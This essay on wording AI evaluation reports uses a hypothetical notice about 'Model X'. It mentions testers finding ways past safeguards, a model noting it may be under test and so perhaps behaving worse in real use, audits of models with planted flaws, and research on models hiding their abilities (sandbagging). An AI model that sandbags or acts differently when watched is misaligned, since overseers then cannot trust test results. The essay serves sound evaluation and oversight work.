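> We tested version 2.1 of Model X from 2 to 27 March. The developer let us switch off the safeguards and read the model's written reasoning, but did not show us the training data. With the safeguards off, the model completed 6 of our 20 simulated break-ins. We stopped each attempt after ten hours, so it might complete more with more time. With the safeguards on, four testers spent 200 hours trying to get help with prohibited tasks. They found two ways, one of which still worked after the developer's repairs. In 300 simulated office tasks, the model took no harmful action that the user had not authorised. In 45 of them it wrote that it might be in a test, so it may behave worse in real use. When we ran the office tasks on 40 models with planted flaws and 20 sound ones, we caught 24 of the flawed models and wrongly flagged 3 of the sound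 ones. We did not test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how it behaves in tasks that last more than a day. These findings apply only to version 2.1 with its current safeguards. They lapse on 30 September, or earlier if we learn of a serious incident.

The two notices could describe the same tests. "No dangerous hacking abilities" was wrong, since the model completed six break-ins. Calling the safeguards "robust" hid the fact that there was a working way past them. "Behaves as intended" implied that results from 300 office tasks applied to everything anyone might do with the model.

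The new version also lets readers estimate the risk themselves. The office tasks caught 60% of the flawed models and wrongly flagged 15% of the sound ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, a reader who thought Model X had a 20% chance of having such a flaw should lower that estimate to about 10.5% when the tasks don't flag it.

### Unread caveats, false alarms and missing verdicts

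A news site would probably still reduce the longer notice to a headline that officials had cleared Model X. In 2011 the European Banking Authority warned about almost exactly the funding problem that brought down Dexia, but people remembered the bank's ratio of 10.4%. Evaluators can make careless quotation harder by putting the limits next to each finding and giving no overall grade, but commentators gave European banks their own grades after the authority dropped its pass mark. Careful wording is therefore not enough on its own. Several of the other safeguards, however, protect people who never read the notice. A government can delay a release under rules it has already set, and an evaluator that learns it misses 40% of planted flaws can improve its tests.

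Strict tests can also block useful models. If a government banned every model flagged by an auditor that caught 58% of unsafe models and wrongly flagged 47% of safe ones, it would stop about 12 of the 20 unsafe models in the earlier example and 38 of the 80 safe ones. People who would have used those 38 models well would lose out, mostly without knowing it.

The best answer to the problem of false alarms is to treat a flag as the start of an investigation. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, the human auditor saw some worrying signs in both benign models but still thought each was more likely benign than not, and in a real audit would have followed them up. False alarm rates this high are still a strong objection to automatic bans. Sometimes a remedy is easy enough to apply to every model. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer restored full performance in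 every model that had been hiding its abilities. Testers could do this routinely before measuring a model's abilities, without working out which models were underperforming.

The last objection is that an evaluator who refuses to give a verdict leaves the decision to people who know less. A hospital manager can't do much with a result like 6 break-ins out of 20. Officials have spent weeks with the model and may have seen confidential evidence. If they won't offer an opinion, the manager will probably get one from a salesperson.

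This objection is largely right, and it counts against evaluators who publish only scores. They could also give a judgement about a particular decision, label it as a judgement, and explain what it depends on. METR did this when it called one risk from one model very low and also identified the evidence it found too weak. An official evaluator might advise that Model X is suitable for drafting letters that a person checks, but that the tests don't support giving it unsupervised access to patient records. The manager would then have a usable answer, and the officials would not have to claim that the model is safe when they don't know that it is.
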